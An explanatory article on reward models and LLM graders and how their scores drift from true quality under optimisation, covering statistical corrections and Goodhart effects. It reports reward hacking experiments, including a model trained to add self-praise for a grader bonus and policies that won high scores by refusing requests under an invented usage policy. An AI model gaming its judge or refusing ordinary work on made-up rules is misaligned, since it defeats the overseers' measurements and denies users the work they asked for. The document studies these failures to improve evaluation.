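# Learned judges as authorities and as noisy sensors: how reward models and LLM graders fail under optimisation pressure

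## What is a learned judge, and what does it mean to treat one as an authority or as a sensor?

A learned judge is a trained model that scores or compares the outputs of another AI model. Most learned judges start from large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, and they come in two main forms. A reward model learns from many examples of people preferring one output to another, then gives each new output a single number. An LLM grader follows instructions in ordinary language to mark an output in words or numbers. Developers use both to measure and train AI models.

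Judges are needed for tasks that have no exact check. A program can check a sum against the right answer or run code against tests, but it has no such check for a chatbot's advice on whether to take leftover antibiotics for a sore throat. A good reply gets the medicine right and makes clear which symptoms call for a doctor, but two good replies may have almost no sentences in common. Physicians can grade such replies, but only slowly. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled about 20,000 medical prompts (requests for a model to answer) and had the model in training write 16 answers to each. One pass through the set yields 320,000 answers, which would take physicians about 27,000 hours to grade at five minutes each. Gunjal and colleagues used an LLM grader instead.

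### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, showed hired labelers between four and nine responses to the same prompt, asked for a ranking, and broke each ranking into pairs. Their reward model is a language model with its final, word-predicting layer removed and an output of one number, r, in its place. The fitting rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers output A to output B:

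d = r(A) − r(B)

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the model gives a probability of 0.73 that the labeler chose A. Training tries to minimize the loss, which for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. Training pushes the two scores about 2.7 times as hard if the labeler chose B.

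The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so 102 and 101 give the same 0.73 as any other pair one point apart. A reward model's scores therefore have no natural zero, and a score of 2 alone doesn't show whether an answer is good. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the formula as a useful approximation of human preference, but it is a fairly rough one, because no set of single scores can reproduce the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The labels also contain errors. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A reward model that fitted such data perfectly would reproduce the labelers' average taste, so it could give a high score to a medical answer that suits that taste but is wrong.

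### How an LLM grader gives a verdict

An LLM grader can work from a written instruction, without any fitting. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

The verdict can take several forms. With pointwise scoring, the grader reads one answer and gives it a number. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used whole numbers from 0 to 9. To get a finer signal, they averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the grader gave each one, so 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 makes 7.4. With pairwise comparison, the grader reads two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise verdicts separate close answers better. Landesberg (2026),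 in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100 and got only about 20 distinct values. Those scores tied on 59.8% of a set of matched pairs, while direct comparison tied on 3.9% of the same pairs. However, comparing every pair takes more grading, since eight answers make 28 pairs.

In a rubric check, the grader checks an answer against each of several weighted written criteria, such as whether it tells the patient to seek help if breathing becomes difficult. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Gunjal and colleagues used 7 to 20 criteria for each question.

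### Choosing and training on a score

The simplest way to act on a score is best-of-n. The policy, meaning the model whose outputs the judge scores, writes n answers to one prompt, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the policy. The gain depends on whether the judge can tell the answers apart. Landesberg gives an example with four answers of true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge identifies the best answer, the system gets 0.90, but if the judge ties all four, the system chooses at random and gets 0.74 on average. On 5,000 real prompts with four answers each, selection by GPT-5's pointwise scores achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice.

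In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a prompt, the judge scores the answer, and an update to the policy's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over many rounds. Much recent work uses a variant called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that paper). The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines whether the update makes an answer more or less likely, and how strongly. Scores of 7, 5, 5 and 3 become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 9, 7, 7 and 5 become the same numbers, so a judge that scores every answer two points too high does no harm. But scores of 5.1, 5.0, 5.0 and 4.9 also become the same numbers, which means a trivial difference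 between scores can affect the update as much as a substantial one.

Training on a judge can bring large gains. Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers and then applied reinforcement learning against their reward model. In 85% of comparisons, labelers preferred the resulting model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3.

Optimisation pressure comes from any process that picks or trains outputs for a higher score, including best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Researchers often gauge it by how far the policy has moved from its starting point, usually measured by KL divergence. This is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is now than it was under the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n, the formula is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 for four answers and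 5.9 for a thousand. Many training runs subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its start. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, caution against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n for a similar gain, and a policy can change in ways that add divergence without affecting the score.

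### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is what the developer wants the score to stand for, such as the opinion of careful physicians. Bias is error that depends on features of the answer, such as its length or tone, so it recurs whenever those features do. Noise is the remaining variation, such as when the same answer can get a 7 on one reading and a 6 on the next.

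Zheng and colleagues gave an early example of bias. They took 23 answers containing lists and padded each one by restating its list in different words. As judges, GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 21 cases and GPT-4 in 2.

Averaging reduces noise but not bias. If noise gives single grades a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the mean of 400 independent grades has a standard deviation of only 0.075. But if the grader adds a point whenever an answer sounds confident, the mean for 400 confident answers is still a point too high.

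In training the difference matters more. Noise can win a best-of-n draw for a mediocre answer, but nothing in the text caused the luck, so the policy has nothing to repeat. A bias attaches to something in the text. Answers with the favoured feature beat the rest of their group again and again, and each update makes the feature more common. (This is one route to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

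Wang and colleagues produced the effect on purpose. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical prompts with an LLM grader's score as the reward, then repeated the run with a bonus of 0.5 for any answer that contained self-praise. On HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the ordinary grader, and 36.1 after training with the bonus. They call this pattern, in which the bias part of the score grows while true quality stalls or falls, reward hacking. Two of their eight combinations of bias and dataset produced no hacking, perhaps because the model being trained showed the favoured feature so rarely that there were few examples to reinforce.

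The equation is hard to use because nobody observes true quality directly. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits a related model in which each judge is compared with the others. It infers how good an answer is from the other judges' verdicts and treats the judge's departures from that estimate as error. This exposes a preference peculiar to one judge, but a preference that all the judges share is counted as quality.

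### Authority and sensor

Treating a judge as an authority means letting its score alone decide what counts as good, so nothing can correct the score when it is wrong. Treating a judge as a noisy sensor means taking its score as a reading that has a known error and can be overruled by another reading, such as a physician's grade or the verdict of a different kind of judge.

An LLM grader that marks medical answers from 1 to 10 might give an extra point to any answer that claims to follow current clinical guidelines, whether or not it does. Suppose this grader provides the reward in GRPO, and the model writes 16 answers to a prompt, all of which deserve a 6. Four contain the claim and score 7. After GRPO subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, those four get a push of +1.73 and the other twelve get −0.58, though no answer is better than any other. Training therefore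 makes the claim more common. Once every answer contains it, all the scores are 7 and the pushes fall to zero. The average score has risen from 6.25 to 7, so a developer who looks only at the training curve would think the model had improved.

Suppose the grader keeps its error, but physicians also mark 200 of the same answers, 100 with the claim and 100 without. If grader and physicians typically differ by about two points on a single answer, the difference in the average gap between the two groups has a standard error of 0.28, so a bias of a whole point is easy to detect. The grader is no more accurate than before, but its error no longer determines the result, because the developer can correct for it or discard the training run.

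A judge is an authority when its verdicts are accepted without a further check and a sensor when they are checked against other evidence, whether it is used in training or evaluation. A leaderboard that ranks models only by an LLM grader's verdicts treats the grader as an authority, even though it is used only for evaluation. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* describes a training method that sends a reward model's uncertain cases to a stronger and more expensive LLM grader. The reward model is a sensor in those cases, but it remains an authority where it is confident, so its confident errors go unchecked. The second grader also has to err differently from the first, since two graders that both favour responses that mention guidelines will agree with each other and both be wrong.

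The hardest part of the definition to meet is that the judge's error must be known. *ValueBlindBench* (2026), which concerns LLM graders of investment memos, warns that using an unvalidated grader because real outcomes have not arrived yet "replaces a known noise source with an unknown bias". Measuring a judge's error takes separate tests. Engineers test a light sensor by covering it and measuring the current that still flows, called its dark current. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) do the equivalent in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* by giving a judge two identical answers, so that any preference is an error. Llama-3.1-8B returned a tie on all 40 pairs of ordinary text but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of blank answers. A judge that always returned a tie would pass this test, so Usami and colleagues also check whether the judge picks the better answer when there is one. The results hold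 only for the exact set-up tested, because changing the prompt template or the software that reads the verdict in effect creates a new instrument.

### Why experiments use a reference judge

To study how a judge fails under optimisation pressure, a researcher has to measure true quality at many points during training, often for many judges of different sizes. Gao and colleagues point out that the effects are small and the measurements numerous, so enough human labels would cost too much. They instead used a reference judge, a large reward model they called the gold model, and defined true quality by its scores. They had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs and used most of these to train smaller reward models. The smaller models then acted as training judges, supplying the reward or picking the best of n outputs, while the gold model only scored the results. Liu and colleagues used the open-weight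 model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, to label the data for smaller judges and then to grade the policies trained with those judges.

The training judge learns only from the reference judge, so any disagreement between them is the training judge's error, not the result of a change of labelers or a disagreement among physicians. But although the experiment treats the reference judge as an authority, it is still a learned judge with its own biases. Liu and colleagues found that some of their policies earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b by refusing the user's request, citing a usage policy invented for the occasion, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. The researchers could not tell this from the scores and discovered it when they read the outputs.

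## What can an imperfect judge measure when nothing is trained against it?

An LLM grader that often misjudges single answers can still accurately estimate the share of correct answers in a large set, if we know how often it passes wrong answers and fails right ones. Medicine has long used the same arithmetic. A screening test that misses some patients and raises false alarms can still show how common a disease is, because doctors can measure both error rates and correct for them.

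### From the raw pass rate to true accuracy

Call the share of a model's answers that careful people would mark correct its true accuracy. The judge's sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The answers it passes are a mixture of correct ones that it rightly accepts and incorrect ones that it lets through:

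raw pass rate = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, which is 45% of the total, and 30% of the incorrect ones, which is 15% of the total. The measured accuracy is therefore 0.60, although the true accuracy is 0.5.

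The size of the error depends on the model's true accuracy. With this judge, a model that is always wrong scores 0.30 and one that is always right scores only 0.90. The raw score is correct at a true accuracy of 0.75, too high below that and too low above it. Ten points of real improvement add only six to the score. The scores still rank two models correctly, but only if the judge has the same error rates on both.

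Solving the equation for accuracy gives the correction:

accuracy = (raw pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, which is the true value. Rogan and Gladen published the formula, which is named after them, in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is. The denominator measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad. A judge that flips a coin accepts half of each kind, so its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 and the denominator is zero. Its scores can't be corrected, because they would be the same for any model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the sum is only slightly above 1. Dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the estimated rates.

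### How many trusted labels the correction needs

The two error rates have to come from somewhere, usually a calibration set of answers that both people and the judge have marked. A judge can mark further answers at little cost, so the uncertainty in its raw pass rate can shrink almost to nothing. What remains comes from the calibration set. With m₀ incorrect and m₁ correct answers in that set, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

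[(1 − accuracy)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + accuracy² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce a 95% interval narrower than 0.1. The example is rather favourable because its raw score is 0.30, the score this judge gives a model that is never right. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so the lower half of the interval is cut off. For the model with a raw score of 0.60, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.5 ± 0.09 with 200 labels split evenly between correct and incorrect answers. Narrowing that to ± 0.05 would take about 640 labels.

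An interval of ± 0.09 is wide, but it doesn't overstate the estimate's precision. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues found that the usual interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except near the point where the judge's two kinds of error cancel out. Their corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

If people mark 200 of the model's answers and no judge is used, the interval is ± 0.07, which is narrower than the interval from the judge corrected with those labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the correction can beat human labels alone. Just above that threshold, it does so only for models that are right about half the time. They tested seven judges against votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two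 anonymous models' answers, and none was accurate enough. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. Instead of estimating two error rates, it estimates the judge's average error on the labelled sample and subtracts that from the judge's pass rate on the large set:

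accuracy = judge's pass rate on the large set − (judge's pass rate − human pass rate, both on the labelled sample)

Suppose people grade 200 answers drawn at random from the model's output and accept 100 of them. The judge accepts 90 of those 100 and 30 of the other 100, so it passes 60% of the sample while people pass 50%, an average error of +10 percentage points. If the judge also passes 60% of the large set, the estimated human pass rate for that set is 60% minus 10 points, or 50%.

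The uncertainty now depends on how much the judge's error varies from one answer to the next. In this example the error is +1 on 15% of answers, −1 on 5% and zero on the other 80%, which gives a variance of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the human marks. Estimating an average takes fewer labels when the values vary less, so the judge helps here. A poor judge's error can vary more than the human marks do, and the method then makes the estimate less certain. A tuned version avoids this by weighting the judge's marks, with a weight near zero when they carry little information. The best weight in this example is about 0.63.

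Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. For the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, a true accuracy of 0.5, 200 trusted labels and an unlimited supply of judged answers, the formulas give these results:

| Method | 95% interval | Human labels that would do as well alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ± 0.09 | 120 |
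| Human labels, no judge | ± 0.07 | 200 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 0.06 | 263 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ± 0.055 | 320 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference never has a larger variance than Rogan–Gladen, and that the variances are equal only when the judge is perfect. Part of the reason is that Rogan–Gladen estimates the judge's error rates from the labelled sample but doesn't use the fact that people accepted half of that sample, which is direct evidence of the model's accuracy.

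The gap can be very large with real judges. Chen and colleagues used human votes on Claude Opus 4 against each of three other models, with 10% of the votes as the labelled sample and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. With Rogan–Gladen, the 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is almost uninformative for a number between 0 and 1. With the tuned method, they were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. That is still slightly wider than the textbook formula gives for human votes alone, which is about 0.24 to 0.26 for the 41 to 49 labels in these samples.

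Rogan–Gladen has one advantage, which is that it ignores the mix of good and bad answers in the labelled set and so can be reused when that mix changes. Suppose a developer uses the 200 labelled answers from the old model to evaluate a new one with a true accuracy of 0.8. The judge passes 78% of the new model's answers. Subtracting the old average error of 0.10 gives 0.68, which is too low because the average error depends on the mix. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.78 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 0.80. Because one labelled set can serve many models, Rogan–Gladen may need fewer labels in total for twenty models, even if it looks wasteful for one.

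This works only if the judge's error rates are the same for every model, and there is no general reason to expect that. A stronger model's mistakes may be more plausible and so harder to catch. In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2 as judge had an estimated specificity of 0.64 when Claude Opus 4 was compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.50 when Claude Opus 4 was compared with Qwen3-235B, although samples this small could produce such a gap by chance. Training a model against the judge threatens the assumption much more directly, as a later section discusses.

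When labels are very scarce, a third approach accepts a little bias in exchange for a less variable estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a range that the labelled sample makes plausible. As long as the range is right, this prevents the method from settling on implausible error rates that happen to fit a few labels, but a wrong range biases the estimate. The mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than with other methods, and up to about 30% lower when Shen and colleagues also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence and treated each group separately.

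### Why a judge can't replace most of the labels

These are modest savings for a technique whose attraction is that it replaces expensive human marking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that cleverer statistics won't change this very much. They prove that when both judge and people give right-or-wrong marks, no unbiased method can have a lower variance than tuned prediction-powered inference. The most it can achieve depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's marks and the trusted ones:

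effective number of labels ≤ trusted labels / (1 − ρ²)

For the judge in the table, ρ² is 0.375, so combining its marks with 200 trusted labels can give an estimate at most as precise as 320 trusted labels would give alone. Having the judge mark another million answers wouldn't raise that limit, because its average error must still be estimated from the 200 trusted labels.

Their main result concerns new models, which may well be better than any judge available to grade them. Suppose the judge's labels match the trusted labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are right. Then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of trusted labels a developer needs, for example from 1,000 to 500.

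Suppose a model gets 90 answers in 100 right, and a judge makes ten mistakes in marking them. If the judge passes everything, it agrees with people 90% of the time but provides no information. At best, it catches all ten wrong answers and also rejects ten right ones, so half of its rejections are false alarms and ρ² is only 0.44. If it instead passes five wrong answers and rejects five right ones, ρ² is 0.20, and 200 labels are worth about 250. A good model makes few mistakes, and a judge that errs just as often can't reliably distinguish them from right answers.

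The proof assumes right-or-wrong marks, unbiased estimates and labels drawn uniformly at random. Dorner and colleagues find much the same limit for prediction-powered inference when marks are graded instead of right-or-wrong. The proof also assumes that the judge is no more accurate at judging than the model is at the task, which is the assumption most open to dispute. Some answers are much easier to check than to produce, and a judge may be a specialist or may mark a weaker model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the ceiling rises from two to four.

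In their experiments, the twofold limit on the saving mostly held. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, the saving exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. However, the judge marked answers on this test by comparing them with its own, so judging could not be easier than answering. MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbot answers and experts supplied the trusted verdicts, is more telling, and the saving stayed below two there as well. The models in these experiments are now old, but the argument concerns the judge's accuracy relative to the model's, so a stronger judge doesn't increase the saving if the models it marks have improved just as much.

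A judge weaker than the models it marks can also rank them in the wrong order. If yes-or-no questions are marked against the judge's own answers, and every model gets right everything the judge gets right, a model loses a mark only when it is correct and the judge is wrong. The best model therefore comes last. Real cases are less extreme, but the ranking of ten leading models on MMLU changed substantially when Dorner and colleagues marked them against Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were correct.

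### Why high agreement is not a licence to skip the correction

Researchers often justify uncorrected judge scores by showing that the judge agreed closely with people on a validation sample. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated judges with various biases and counted how often a standard test found a difference between two equally good systems, which should happen 5% of the time. With ratings on a five-point scale, these false findings were most frequent when agreement between judge and humans was about 0.8 to 0.9, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect.

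This result arises because a significance test compares the difference between two systems with the random variation in their scores. A judge with little random error will agree well with people, but the low noise also makes even a slight preference for one system's style easier for the test to detect. With right-or-wrong marks, higher agreement reduced the risk of false findings but did not remove it. One strongly biased judge still produced them about 37% of the time at a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.81.

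Bias can also hide a real difference. In a simulated example, Arawjo compares two sets of instructions for an AI that writes feedback after practice job interviews. The new instructions make the feedback shorter and improve it by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge favours long text. It scores the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the change looks useless, even though the judge's agreement with human marks is 0.83. After a prediction-powered correction based on 15 labelled items for each version, the new instructions are ahead by 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The correction doesn't require knowing that the judge favours length, because it uses the labels to estimate the judge's average error on each version, whatever the cause.

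Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies corrections of this kind to the tests that researchers commonly use. It estimates the value of a labelled sample with a version of Dorner and colleagues' formula that allows for a limited number of judged answers:

effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all judged answers))

With 30 labels among 1,000 judged answers and a ρ² of 0.4, the estimate is as precise as one from 49 labels without the judge. The simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if it is below 0.2, where the gain is too small to justify the effort. If the model being evaluated is at least as accurate as its judge, Dorner and colleagues' limit caps ρ² at 0.5, so the target range is only 0.4 to 0.5.

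Arawjo also recommends at least 30 labels for each system under comparison, and evalstats does not report corrected results with fewer than 15. The labelled answers must be a random sample, and the researcher must not use them to improve the judge's prompt. Rewording the prompt until the judge agrees with these labels will make its error look smaller than it is on the other answers.

### When correcting for length makes a judge worse

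*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge's comparisons don't contain the information needed to correct a known bias. If a judge is biased towards long answers, for example, its comparisons alone aren't enough to estimate that bias and subtract it from the score, so this method can't save the expense of collecting trusted labels.

One extension of the Bradley–Terry model splits each score into quality plus a bonus for length. Suppose the judge's comparisons put a long answer one point above a short one. The long answer may be a point better, or it may be no better and have received a one-point bonus. Adding a point to the quality of every long answer and taking a point off the bonus leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so more data can't show which explanation is right. In 48 sets of answers compared by real judges, every size of bonus fitted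 equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

Software that fits such a model will still report a figure for the bonus, but only by assuming something extra, usually that length and quality are unrelated. It then treats as bias whatever part of the score rises with length. If longer answers really are better, the correction removes real differences in quality from the scores. This happened on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, where longer summaries tended to be better. The judge's ranking recovered 52% of the summaries that belonged at the top before the correction, and 43% after it. On Nectar, a set of ranked chatbot answers, the figure fell from 58% to 52%, although the reference ranking there came from GPT-4, which itself favours detailed answers.

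The opposite happened on LLMBar, which includes pairs designed so that the worse answer looks more attractive. In one group of these pairs, the longer answer was better only 13% of the time, but GPT-4o-mini chose it 40% of the time. Adjusting for length and formatting raised the judge's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. But Xu and colleagues fitted that adjustment using human verdicts, so the improvement shows that length was misleading on those pairs but doesn't provide a way to discover this without labels.

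A few labels may be enough to decide whether to correct the scores at all. Xu and colleagues tried a rule that applies the correction only if the corrected scores agree with a few trusted comparisons at least as well as the original scores do. When length was a true sign of quality, the rule never applied the correction with ten or more comparisons, in 6,000 trials at each sample size. But it was too cautious when length was misleading, failing to apply the correction in about two fifths of cases even with 40 comparisons.

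The other solution is to write the same content in a short and a long version and have the judge compare them. Quality is then equal by design, so any consistent preference for the long version must be bias. The test may also show little bias to correct. In Xu and colleagues' test, the correction helped five cheaper judges considerably but did almost nothing for the strongest ones.

### Measuring an average and choosing an answer

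Errors can cancel in an average, and a correction can remove much of the error that remains. Neither helps a system that has to pick one of four answers to a single prompt. In Landesberg's best-of-four study, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across 5,000 prompts, which many developers would consider respectable. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, which helps explain why the judge's choices achieved 21% of the possible gain.

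The overall figure is higher because some prompts are harder than others. Suppose every answer to an easy question deserves about 9 out of 10 and every answer to a hard one about 4. If a judge gives all the easy answers a 9 and all the hard ones a 4, its scores will correlate almost perfectly with true quality across the whole set, but they won't show which of four answers to the hard question is best. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts made up 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in the judge's. The overall correlation may be useful to a developer comparing the average quality of two systems, but best-of-n depends entirely on differences between answers to the same prompt, which this judge measured poorly.

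Ties made it even weaker. GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs from the same prompt, and at least two answers shared the top score on 99% of prompts. The system picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

Some of the lost information could be recovered. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg asked the same judge to compare the two answers directly instead of scoring each one separately, and the share of the possible gain it captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the separate scores had tied but one answer was better according to the reference, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore often tell apart answers to which it had given the same score. The 61.2% is not comparable with the 21% from the main study, because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs included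 a deliberately bad answer.

Asking judges to compare answers directly doesn't always help either. When Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four answers, they did worse than when they scored each answer separately. GPT-4.1-mini's share of the possible gain fell from 26.2% to 12.3% on 100 prompts, and GPT-5's fell from 79.8% to 68.6% on 40 prompts, while the comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% here is far from its 21% on the 5,000 prompts, so no single figure of this kind should be taken as a property of the judge.

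Calibrating a judge's scores so that their averages match trusted labels doesn't change their order, so the same answer wins. When Landesberg calibrated the scores of five judges, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the share of the possible gain they achieved hardly changed. A better judge did raise that share. On a shared set of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and achieved 69.4% of the possible gain, while Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.23 and achieved 18.6%.

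The choice of test answers can make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added one deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt in the main study, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its share of the possible gain from 21% to 67%, though its ability to separate the four original answers did not change. Developers therefore need to test a judge on good answers to learn whether it can choose between them.

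## Why do judge scores and true quality separate under optimisation?

A judge's measured error rates apply to answers like the ones it was tested on. When a developer selects high-scoring answers or trains a model to produce them, the score usually rises faster than true quality, and quality may eventually fall. This is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

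### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four types, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a high score is partly due to random error in the judge's scoring. Choosing the highest-scoring answer therefore favours overrated answers as well as good ones.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation selects answers unlike those for which the score was a good guide to quality. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limits. In Gao and colleagues' example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

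Causal Goodhart occurs when optimisation increases a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

In adversarial Goodhart, a second party games the measure to serve its own goals. The usual illustration is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that their results might not extend to models that could.

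### Why simple noise can't explain a decline

Suppose a judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An answer scores 4. It might have a quality of 4 and no noise, but a quality of 2 with noise of 2 is about 55 times likelier, because under a normal distribution two fairly unusual values are much more probable than one extreme value. The general formula is

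expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

which gives 4 × 1/2 = 2. If the noise had a variance of 3, the expected quality would be 1.

With best-of-n, the developer therefore gets lower quality than the score indicates. If the policy writes 1,000 answers, the winner has an average score of about 4.6 but an average true quality of only 2.3, compared with 3.2 if a perfect judge had chosen. Still, more selection never makes the result worse. The winner of only four answers has an average quality of 0.7, and the highest-scoring answer is still the best choice. Gao and colleagues, who prove the formula, point out that quality would always rise with the score if this were the only problem, but in their experiments it didn't.

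### How quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues used a reference judge with 6 billion parameters and training judges with between 3 million and 3 billion. To compare judges of different sizes, they trained each on 90,000 comparisons and kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters. With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the training judge's score kept rising, while the reference judge's score rose at first and then fell.

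Two formulas fit the reference scores well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true quality is

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the judge and the method. Roughly, α is the rate of early improvement and β is the strength of the effect that later reverses it. (The formula for reinforcement learning doesn't hold very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.)

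The KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on n, so each n has a known place on the curve. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the results are:

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

In this example, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, a KL divergence of 4, and falls to zero at d = 4, a KL divergence of 16. Sampling 16 answers achieves 90% of the largest possible gain. The peak comes at about 147 answers, and a developer who goes far beyond that wastes a great deal of computation before doing serious harm.

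In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Doubling d therefore takes about twice as much training, whereas in the best-of-n example it takes increasing n from 147 to 24 million. On the fitted curve for reinforcement learning, the whole gain in reference score is gone once d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak reference score than best-of-n.

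Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000. They then tested its predictions in an experiment with n up to 60,000, and the curve still fitted.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a 12-million-parameter training judge scored highest out of 10 was a sponge, which the reference judge scored 0.48. With 100 answers, the winner was a muddled description of a tornado. The training judge's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the reference score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 answers, the winner was a pothole, and the reference score rose to 0.55.

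### What moves the peak

True quality peaked higher when the training judge was larger. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the judge's size, but β fell steadily. A larger judge therefore didn't speed up early progress, but it allowed more optimisation before quality declined.

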